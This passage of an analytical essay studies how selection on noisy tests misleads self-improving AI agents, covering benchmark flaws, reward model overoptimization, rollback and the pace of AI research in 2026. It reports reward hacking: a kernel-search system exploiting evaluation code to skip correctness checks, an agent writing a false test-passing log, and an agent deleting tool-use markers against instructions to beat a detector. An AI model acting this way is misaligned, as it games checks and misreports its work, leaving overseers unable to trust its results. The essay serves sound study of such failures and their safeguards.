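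The essay also distinguishes two possible gaps, one between the AI's current estimate U and its formal target T, and another between T and V. For a self-upgrade, U is the gain on 100 tasks, T is the gain over all tasks of that kind, and V is the true effect. Learning closes the gap between U and T but not the gap between T and V.

Closing one gap can even remove a safeguard against the other. In Yudkowsky's example, people badly define an AI's target in terms of what human brains want. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats human protests as evidence about its target. Once it has scanned a brain, it is certain that the target calls for giving people heroin, and it learns nothing more about the target from protests. Similarly, an agent that has tested an edit on 100,000 tasks no longer has a statistical reason to distrust a very high score.

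Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has yet worked out convincingly when the curse applies. Kwa and colleagues proved theorems that settle some cases, but mostly those where the error is independent of the true value. When an exploit damages the agent, the error is not independent of the true value.

### Searches that found flaws in the test

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented a system that rewrites AI operations as faster kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The system did not modify itself, but an AI could use such kernels to run faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of 1.34 times over 250 tasks and a maximum of 381 times. Outside analysts could not confirm the company's figures. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news report, quotes the company's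 admission that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it skip the check for correct results in a number of cases.

The company's researchers later measured how much such flaws could matter. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for kernels. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all the tasks but 1.49 times after they excluded the flawed ones. Excluding tasks changes the mix, so the difference doesn't exactly measure the overstatement, but about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. Some false speedups reached 50 to 120 times, and timing those kernels more often would have made the false figures more precise without correcting them.

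Some of the flaws were in the tasks, such as slow reference programs and outputs that hardly depended on the input, and others were in the checks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that KernelBench's random inputs did not vary enough in shape or memory layout, and that a kernel could obtain the reference program's answer instead of computing its own. The benchmark also accepted a kernel whose parallel threads could interfere with each other.

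Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which an agent did modify itself. The language model behind the agent sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything. In one instance, it wrote a false log of unit tests passing. The log stayed in the agent's working text, and the agent later took it as evidence that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues set up a separate run to fix this fault. Their program added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. A scoring function then searched the model's own text for those markers. Any it found there would show that the model had imitated a tool call. The score, which had a maximum of 2, also rewarded actual tool use. One agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached 2 after two modifications because it had removed the markers, despite instructions to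 leave them alone. Its model could still invent results, but the scoring function could no longer detect them.

This test used three tasks, but the version that falsified its record would also have scored perfectly on 3,000. An agent that kept the best-scoring version would have chosen it over the version that partly fixed the problem. The researchers had hidden the scoring function from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

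### Selection against a learned score

Similar problems occur when the test is itself a neural network. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The number of answers, n, is the search breadth K. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this in a simulation in which one reward model stood in for human judgment as the "gold standard" and supplied the labels for training others. When the researchers selected answers with one of the trained models, its score kept rising with K, but the gold score rose and then fell. They fitted the change in the gold score with

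d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln K − (K − 1)/K).

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with K, losing the gain can take many more answers than reaching the peak. If the score peaked at 10 answers, it would return to its starting level at about 740.

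Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat reward hacking as a winner's curse. As selection gets stricter, the true reward can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Let x be the share of answers that a given answer outscores, and let its true reward be x − x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰/2. The selected answer's true reward averages 0.53 for the best of 3 answers, 0.31 for the best of 50 and 0.46 for the best of 1,000. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without that condition, an agent that sees its results worsen can't be sure they will keep worsening.

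*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds the rise and fall in standard best-of-n sampling and proposes pessimistic scoring as a remedy. The reasoning is that a reward model makes its worst mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the selection should favor familiar ones. The drawback for self-upgrades is that a real breakthrough may also look unfamiliar.

### Rare failures

An edit that deletes a user's files in one task out of a thousand lowers the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, far too little to affect a choice based on 100 tasks. The agent may also never see the failure. If an edit fails with probability p on each task, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A clean record on 100 tasks is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.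 The approximation is poor for only three tasks, where the exact limit is 63%.

Selection makes clean records less informative. Suppose 100 edits each fail on 3% of tasks. Any given edit has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tasks without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 100 edits does so is 99%. If the agent picks an edit because of its clean record on n tasks, the Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates raises the 95% upper confidence limit on that edit's failure rate from 3/n to about 7.6/n.

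More tasks would reduce this uncertainty, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000, the agent needs to complete about 300,000 tasks without a failure, even for an edit it chose before testing. If the failure occurs only under conditions that the test never includes, such as a full disk or a job that lasts for weeks, adding more tasks of the same kind will not reveal it.

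### Effects on later improvement

An edit can also make the agent better or worse at producing further edits without changing its current score. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect in coding agents that rewrite themselves. The researchers compared each agent's benchmark score with the best score any of its descendants reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and an earlier system called SICA, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the benchmark and the method of calculation.

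Ordinary noise probably explains part of that weakness. If two agents get different results on a quarter of 60 tasks, the noise in each agent's score is about 4.6 points. If the agents' true abilities also had a spread of 4.6 points, a perfect link between present ability and later improvement would produce a correlation of only about 0.7. The best descendant's score is noisy too, and it tends to be higher for agents with more descendants. So the results show that the current score predicts later improvement poorly, but not how much of the mismatch would remain after more testing.

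The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the pooled success rate of the agent and all its descendants. This measure correlated with the best later score at 0.51 to 0.87, after the most closely related results were removed to keep the comparison fair. After 800 task runs, its best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best solved 53.3%. This two-task difference is weak evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produces better final agents, although it used less than half the computing time.

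There is also direct evidence that a drop in score can be worth accepting. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, and the keep-if-better rule would have rejected both. The rule could also wrongly keep an edit that raises today's score by adding special cases that make the next edit harder to write.

### Changes to how the agent learns

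Some upgrades change how the agent learns from data. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that may expand the family of rules it can learn. They measure the family's capacity by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples for which every possible labeling is matched by some rule in the family. A family with very high capacity can fit almost any set of examples perfectly, including patterns that arose by chance, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that a rule will work on new cases.

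Their main theorem is that a self-modifying agent keeps a guarantee of learning from a limited amount of data, whatever its source, only if the capacity the agent can reach has a fixed upper limit. Without that limit, a series of changes that each improve the agent's measured performance can leave it without the guarantee. The tension in the paper's title is between a change's immediate usefulness and the agent's ability to learn reliably afterwards.

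Under one proposed rule, an agent accepts a new version only if it lowers the validation error by at least 2ε + τ and stays below a capacity limit chosen before the agent sees the validation data. Here ε bounds the gap between the validation error and the true error, and τ is the required real improvement. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 30%, can't fall below 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

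In one experiment, the test loss was 0.350 with the two gates and 0.409 when capacity could grow freely. But the guarantee requires large improvements. Ignoring constants, ε is about √(K/n), where K here is the capacity limit and n is the number of validation examples. With a capacity limit of only 100 and 10,000 validation examples, ε is 10 percentage points, and a change would have to lower the error by more than 20 points.

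The theorem also concerns the worst possible source of data. Large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than this theory allows, so an agent that crosses the boundary loses a guarantee but may still learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin reply that one oversized model may do well, but the risk builds up over hundreds of changes. Their small-scale experiments illustrate the danger but don't show how often it would arise in a modern AI.

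### Remedies

Averaging J tests with independent flaws reduces systematic error, lowering b² to b²/J. With four such tests and unlimited tasks, the winner among 1,000 edits in the first table would have a measured gain of 4.6 points and a true gain of 2.3, compared with 7.2 and 1.4 with one test. Flaws that the tests share don't average out, so if they account for half of b², even an unlimited number of tests would leave the winner overrated by 3.7 points.

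Lange, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, which checks each kernel with several inputs and starting states. When they measured speed on input sizes that the search had not used, some simple kernels lost much of their advantage, while a more complex one kept it. They also had language models screen kernels for errors before the hardware tests, and the models were 73 to 82% accurate. Imperfect screening mainly delays the problem until the search covers more candidates. In the example with one exploit per thousand edits, a checker that caught four out of five exploits would raise the true gain of the edit selected from 1,000 from −5.1 points to +0.8. With the same checker and 10,000 edits, the true gain would be about −8 points.

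An agent also needs to keep one kind of test out of the selection. Wang, Piękos and colleagues evolved an agent on SWE-bench Verified, where its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the SWE-bench Lite tasks it had not seen, its score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, about two thirds as much. However, the standard error is probably about 3.5 points, and the two benchmarks are too similar to expose flaws they share.

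A second safeguard is an evaluator that the upgrade can't change, which the Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee also requires. Zhang and colleagues suggest making part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and halt the rest. In their own experiment, the agent altered the record that the scoring function read, not the function itself. The agent's own code produced that record, so the unmodifiable part has to include the record-keeping too. A safer design would record tool use from outside the agent, for instance in the isolated environment where its commands run. That would stop this kind of tampering but not an edit that exploits weak tasks, as many of the kernels did.

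Trial use comes closest to measuring the true effect, because the agent does its actual work. If a new version handles a small share of that work and fails once per thousand tasks, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its first 3,000. The agent can then restore the old version if someone notices the failure and the damage is reversible. The archive, which records every change, helped Sakana AI's researchers notice a problem by letting them trace the perfect score to the missing markers.

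Rollback can also deal with effects that appear late. The Success-Story Algorithm, which Schmidhuber and Zhao introduced in 1996, reviews past self-modifications at checkpoints and undoes those that were not followed by higher long-term reward. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it evaluates a change by what comes after it. This takes longer than running a benchmark, and when several changes are made close together, it is hard to tell which one raised the reward.

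The agent can also limit its search. Yudkowsky discusses mild optimization, in which an AI aims for a good result without pushing for the highest possible score. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects that this weakens the bias without eliminating it. Under the first table's assumptions, with b at 2 and unlimited tasks, stopping at 10 edits instead of 1,000 reduces the overstatement only from 5.8 points to 2.8, and it also halves the true gain from 1.4 points to 0.7. Stopping early improves the chosen edit only if the highest scores come from exploits or similar errors.

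To find the right stopping point, the agent needs some measurements of the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards to estimate where the true reward peaks. For self-upgrades, that would mean trying out a number of candidates, including some with very high scores, or evaluating them much more carefully. If only one edit in a thousand is an exploit, a sample of 30 ordinary edits would probably contain none, and the agent would wrongly conclude that it could safely search further.

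## Does the curse slow recursive self-improvement?

The curse alone hardly slows recursive self-improvement, because one fresh test of the winner gives a score that selection hasn't inflated, however many candidates it beat. The larger obstacle is that telling real gains from noise takes far more testing as the gains shrink. This matters most when proposed changes are usually harmful, when test tasks take a long time and when mistakes are hard to undo. AI companies have published figures on the pace of their research, but those figures don't measure how much progress the companies lose to selection error.

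### The argument for a brake

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The argument that the curse slows this process has four steps. An AI must judge its upgrades by noisy tests. The more candidates it compares, the more the winner's score overstates its value. A careful AI must therefore test more or accept some harmful upgrades. Testing takes time and computing power, and more of both as progress continues, because the remaining improvements are smaller.

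Some upgrades can be tested with little or no noise. If an edit only makes a program faster, the AI can sometimes prove that the old and new versions give the same results, and then time both. Changes to how a model trains can also be scored precisely. In Karpathy's autoresearch run, an edit worth a tenth of the night's total gain would still stand out from the noise. Noise is a much bigger problem when the measure is a success rate, as in the running example, where 5 points of noise can hide almost any effect a single edit is likely to have.

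A wide search inflates the winner's score, but correcting for this takes only modest extra testing. Even an AI with no fresh tasks for retesting the winner can correct for 10,000 candidates with about as much extra testing per candidate as it would need to detect gains half the size.

### What a point of progress costs

The number of tasks needed to confirm a gain of Δ is proportional to 1/Δ². When gains are smaller, the AI also needs more upgrades to improve by the same amount, so the number of test tasks needed per point gained is proportional to 1/Δ³. The table assumes, as before, that the two versions disagree on a quarter of the tasks.

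| Gain per upgrade | Tasks to confirm one upgrade | Upgrades needed to gain 4 points | Tasks per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 970 | 1 | 240 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 2 | 1,900 |
| 1 point | 15,500 | 4 | 15,500 |
| 0.5 points | 62,000 | 8 | 124,000 |

Each time the gain per upgrade halves, a point of progress takes eight times as much testing. An AI with a fixed testing budget would then progress at an eighth of its former speed, unless each test run used only an eighth as much of that budget as before.

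The factor of eight assumes that small edits change as many results as large ones. If the share of tasks on which the old and new versions disagree shrinks in proportion to the gain, the testing needed per point gained rises only fourfold each time the gain halves. In the best case, an edit that adds half a point fixes a few failures and breaks nothing, and the AI can confirm it with about 1,300 tasks instead of 62,000. An agent whose results vary from run to run needs more tasks than that, because even two runs of the same version disagree on some tasks.

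Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove that in the worst case, testing an upgrade must take more runs as the agent improves. Let u be the gap between an agent's average reward and the maximum of 1, and let Z be the share of its outputs that count as failures. They consider a candidate that either closes half the gap or widens it by the same amount. A test that approves the harmful version at most one time in eight, and the helpful version at least half the time, needs at least Z/(10u) runs on average when the candidate is harmful. If Z stays the same, halving the gap doubles this minimum. The available gain also halves, so the minimum number of runs per unit of reward gained rises fourfold.

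The minimum number of runs is tiny. It is two when Z is 20% and the gap is 1 percentage point, which is possible if failed outputs still earn partial credit. The theorem therefore shows how the required number of runs grows, but not how large it is. The validation method that the paper analyzes needs far more runs, because the number of tasks and the number of repeats per task both grow as 1/u², so the total grows as 1/u⁴. It needs the repeats because it measures losses task by task. A simple comparison of average scores does not need them.

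### Accepting some bad upgrades

An AI can adopt upgrades on weak evidence and still improve, as long as the good changes it adopts outweigh the bad ones. The table compares keeping any change that scores better on 100 tasks with keeping only changes whose gain is significant at the 5% level on 15,500 tasks. Each proposed change adds or removes 1 point, and the AI tests each one separately.

| Share of proposals that help | Rule | Average change per proposal | Tasks per point gained |
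|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Keep-if-better, 100 tasks | +0.08 | 1,300 |
| Half | Significance test, 15,500 tasks | +0.40 | 39,000 |
| One in ten | Keep-if-better, 100 tasks | −0.32 | None gained |
| One in ten | Significance test, 15,500 tasks | +0.08 | 194,000 |

When half the proposals help, an AI that keeps any upgrade scoring better on 100 tasks adopts 42% of the harmful ones, but it still gains each point with a thirtieth of the testing that the strict test requires. It needs about five times as many proposals, though these may be easy to generate. When only one in ten helps, this light test makes the AI steadily worse, and the strict test requires an extremely large amount of testing for each point gained. If the one good proposal in ten added 5 points instead of 1, the light test would roughly break even.

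A well-calibrated AI expects the top-scoring upgrade to perform worse than its score, so it doesn't plan its budget around an inflated number. Calibration also keeps the AI from getting worse, but it can't make up for too little evidence about which upgrades help. Suppose the AI knows that one proposal in ten adds a point and the rest remove one, and it tests each on 100 tasks, where the current and edited versions get different results on 25. It should then adopt an edit only if the measured gain is above about 27 points. The largest possible gain is 25, so the AI adopts nothing and stops improving.

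The share of good proposals therefore matters more than the number of candidates. That share could stay high for longer if more capable AIs propose better changes, but Hu and Tang found little sign of this when they used a stronger model as the writer.

### Testing several changes as one bundle

An AI can also combine many small changes and confirm them together. Suppose it runs ten separate searches, each time picking the edit that scores best out of 100 on a set of 100 tasks. The edits' true effects average zero, with a spread of 1 point. Each winner then improves true performance by about half a point. If the effects add up, the ten edits together produce a gain of about 5 points, which the AI can confirm with 620 to 1,240 fresh tasks, depending on how many task results the combined edits change. Confirming the edits one by one would take about 620,000 tasks in total.

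The bundle test adds only about 1% to the 100,000 runs that the ten searches needed. Confirmation then no longer limits the agent's progress, but the searches still might. If the edits become more alike and their true spread halves to half a point, the winner of each search improves the agent by only about an eighth of a point. The agent then needs four times as many searches for the same progress, even though confirming the result still takes few runs.

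On average, about three of the ten winning edits in the first bundle lower the score. The bundle's total gain of about 5 points doesn't reveal them, and removing them would raise it to about 7. To identify them, the agent could switch each edit on or off at random for every run, which measures all ten effects at once if the edits don't interact. Detecting a typical harmful edit, which lowers the score by about 0.65 points, would still take roughly 146,000 runs. If only the average score matters, the agent may do better to leave the harmful edits in and use those runs for new searches.

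The AI may have other reasons to examine the edits in a bundle individually. One edit might weaken a security check without affecting the score, and two edits that each work alone may conflict when combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) warns that treating an update as a single unit obscures which lasting changes matter for safety. *SafeEvolve* (2026) instead describes changing one component of the harness at a time, testing the old and new versions on the same tasks, and storing each accepted edit with the evidence for it and the information needed to undo it. This makes the cause of a change much clearer but gives up the savings from bundling.

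A bundle's value can also depend on the model that uses it. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), the same skill, a set of written instructions for an agent, improved leading models' results but left weaker models' results unchanged or worse. An AI that replaces its underlying model may therefore have to retest changes it confirmed with the old one. The paper's experiments tested several skills together, so each skill's contribution cannot be determined from the combined score.

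### Parallel tests and long tasks

An AI that can run enough copies of itself in parallel can finish a 62,000-task test in the time the slowest task takes. This doesn't reduce the total computing power required, so the factor of eight still applies there.

Confirming a gain takes much more running time when the test tasks are long. Anthropic reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could work on a task for at least 16 hours. If every test task took 16 hours of running time, confirming a 2-point gain would take about 14 years of combined running time for the two versions. Enough copies running in parallel could finish within a day, but someone would first have to prepare 3,900 such tasks and a reliable way to grade them. METR had already reached the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. As AI systems improve, the supply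 of hard tasks may therefore limit testing before computing power does.

Some tests also have a minimum duration. An agent testing how an edit affects three weeks of continuous work has to wait three weeks. If every round depends on the previous one, it can complete at most 17 rounds a year, however many copies it runs. It could develop several versions in parallel, but would later have to test how well their changes work together. i-SCOOP, summarizing a Google DeepMind report on possible routes to superintelligence, points out that even fully automated researchers must run experiments and wait for physical results, which limits how fast improvements can build on each other.

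### Undoing a bad upgrade

If the AI saves each version of itself before a change, it can go back when something goes wrong. This makes light testing safer, and some existing loops include a way to undo changes. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a language model proposed two edits per round, each with a condition for undoing it. The loop ran each candidate four times on 48 tasks and rejected it if its average score dropped by more than 0.02 or if certain errors became more common. After adopting an edit, the loop measured the new version again before the next round. This second measurement removed luck from random variation between runs, but not luck in which 48 tasks the loop used.

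The AI still has to notice that an upgrade was bad. It can learn this from its ordinary work if somebody can grade the results, but small losses take a long time to detect. An agent that succeeds at half its jobs and splits them between the old and new versions needs about 3,400 jobs on each to detect a 3-point drop in its success rate. It would need half as many if both versions did the same jobs, because differences in difficulty between jobs would not affect the comparison. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends gradual releases that split jobs between versions, known as canary deployments, along with held-out tests and evidence of why an edit helped. A busy agent could finish thousands of jobs in a day, while one that designs experiments might take years.

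Restoring the old version doesn't undo everything the new one did. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) says rollback "covers only effects within its recovery model", meaning those its designers made it able to reverse. It can restore code or memory, but it can't unsend an email or recover stolen data. The paper therefore recommends limits on spending and separate permission for actions with serious consequences.

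Later upgrades can also make an old mistake harder to undo. If the AI built ten improvements on top of a harmful edit, it can either restore the version before the edit and lose all ten, or remove only the edit and test whether the ten still work without it. The problem is worse if the faulty version produced training data for its successor, because restoring the old code doesn't remove what the new model learned. Rollback therefore works well for changes to prompts and tools, but less well for an AI that acts in the outside world or trains later models.

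### Finding upgrades and certifying them

An AI can stop improving because it no longer finds good changes, or because its tests can't distinguish them from bad ones. Cai and colleagues separate these two problems. If each attempt produces a suitable change with probability P, N independent attempts produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − P)^N. If P is 1%, four attempts produce at least one suitable change about 4% of the time, and 100 attempts do so about 63% of the time. Even a perfect test can't raise the chance of adopting a suitable change above the chance of producing one.

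Cai and colleagues tried to measure both problems with agents that solve Python programming tasks. Three methods of generating changes each produced 96 outputs, in groups of four. The target was a gain of at least 5 points from tasks that the agent had previously failed, without too much change in the results on the other tasks. The acceptance test used 48 tasks per setting and required strong evidence that a change met both conditions, and it passed only 2 of the 288 outputs. When they also tested the rejected changes, on 56 separate tasks per setting with three runs each, 26 to 39% of the outputs met the target, depending on the method.

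This suggests that certifying changes was a serious bottleneck, but it doesn't mean that a third of the outputs were upgrades. The target allowed results on previously solved tasks to change by up to 50 percentage points on average. For an agent that fails half its tasks, a change could add 5 points on the failures, lose 25 on the rest and still meet the target. The percentages are also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 14 to 65% for the highest one, 39%.

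One rejected change gives clearer evidence. In the original test, it seemed to add 14.6 points on failed tasks, but the cautious lower estimate was 3.8 points, below the required 5. New runs on the separate tasks later showed, with 95% confidence, an overall gain of at least 5.6 points. The agent had found a substantial upgrade but discarded it because 48 tasks were too few to show that it met the threshold.

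The acceptance rule itself can also cap improvement. One of the paper's rules counts the full change it allows on previously solved tasks as a loss, which is the worst case. If it allows a 5-point change and the measurement errors add up to 3 points, an agent with pass/fail tasks can't certify any further upgrade once it solves about 92% of them. A second rule, which subtracts only measured losses, can approve upgrades beyond this point, so a loop that has stalled under the first rule may still have improvements available.

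*Bad Genius* (2026) notes that these results assume the agent keeps facing the same kinds of task. Cai and colleagues offer a correction for gradual change in the tasks, but it lowers the guaranteed gain. An AI that improves quickly will probably take on harder work, so its old test results may become a poor guide just as its remaining gains on the old tasks become too small to measure.

### Does computing power for experiments limit AI research?

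Forethought, a research organization, describes a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become much more capable by finding better algorithms for existing hardware. This would avoid the delays of building new chips. But the computing power available for testing would also be fixed, so the rising amount needed for each point gained would matter more than if the hardware supply kept growing. More efficient algorithms could offset this by reducing the computing power each test run uses.

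Researchers' time can be another limit. In a July note, METR (2026) tried to infer how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers from an eightfold increase in code output. On one interpretation, coding had become at least 23 times faster, and researchers had moved their time to other bottlenecks. Testing could be one of these. If testing takes a fifth of development time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, development becomes only 3.6 times faster, and it can't become more than five times faster unless testing speeds up too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar imbalance among scientists, who use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

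### The pace of AI research in late 2026

Google's own accounts differ. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. But in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

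These statements are compatible if AI does a growing share of the work while progress gets harder, keeping the overall pace about the same. More expensive testing might be one reason progress gets harder, but neither source identifies it as a cause. Google's release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks doesn't settle the question either, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

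Progress at Anthropic seems to have accelerated. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the published figures. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

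Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR report also identified no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If so, noisy testing had not stopped Anthropic from speeding up. It may still have slowed the company, because nobody knows how fast its models would have improved with perfect tests.

Progress can also come mainly from a few large advances, which are easy to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An advance of that size can be detected even with a small test. The 1/Δ² growth in required test size would matter only if such advances ran out and developers had to rely on many small ones.

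Selection error could distort the capability index if a company chose its models by their scores on the benchmarks the index uses. But a constant overstatement would cancel out when METR compared two growth rates. The overstatement would create a false acceleration only if it grew faster than before. Luck alone is unlikely to cause this on an index that combines many benchmarks, but increasingly tuning models to those benchmarks could.

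OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the company's output by lines of code changed, research experiments and an in-house capability index. A failed upgrade can add to the first two counts just as a successful one does. The index measures only the combined effect of all the changes in a model.
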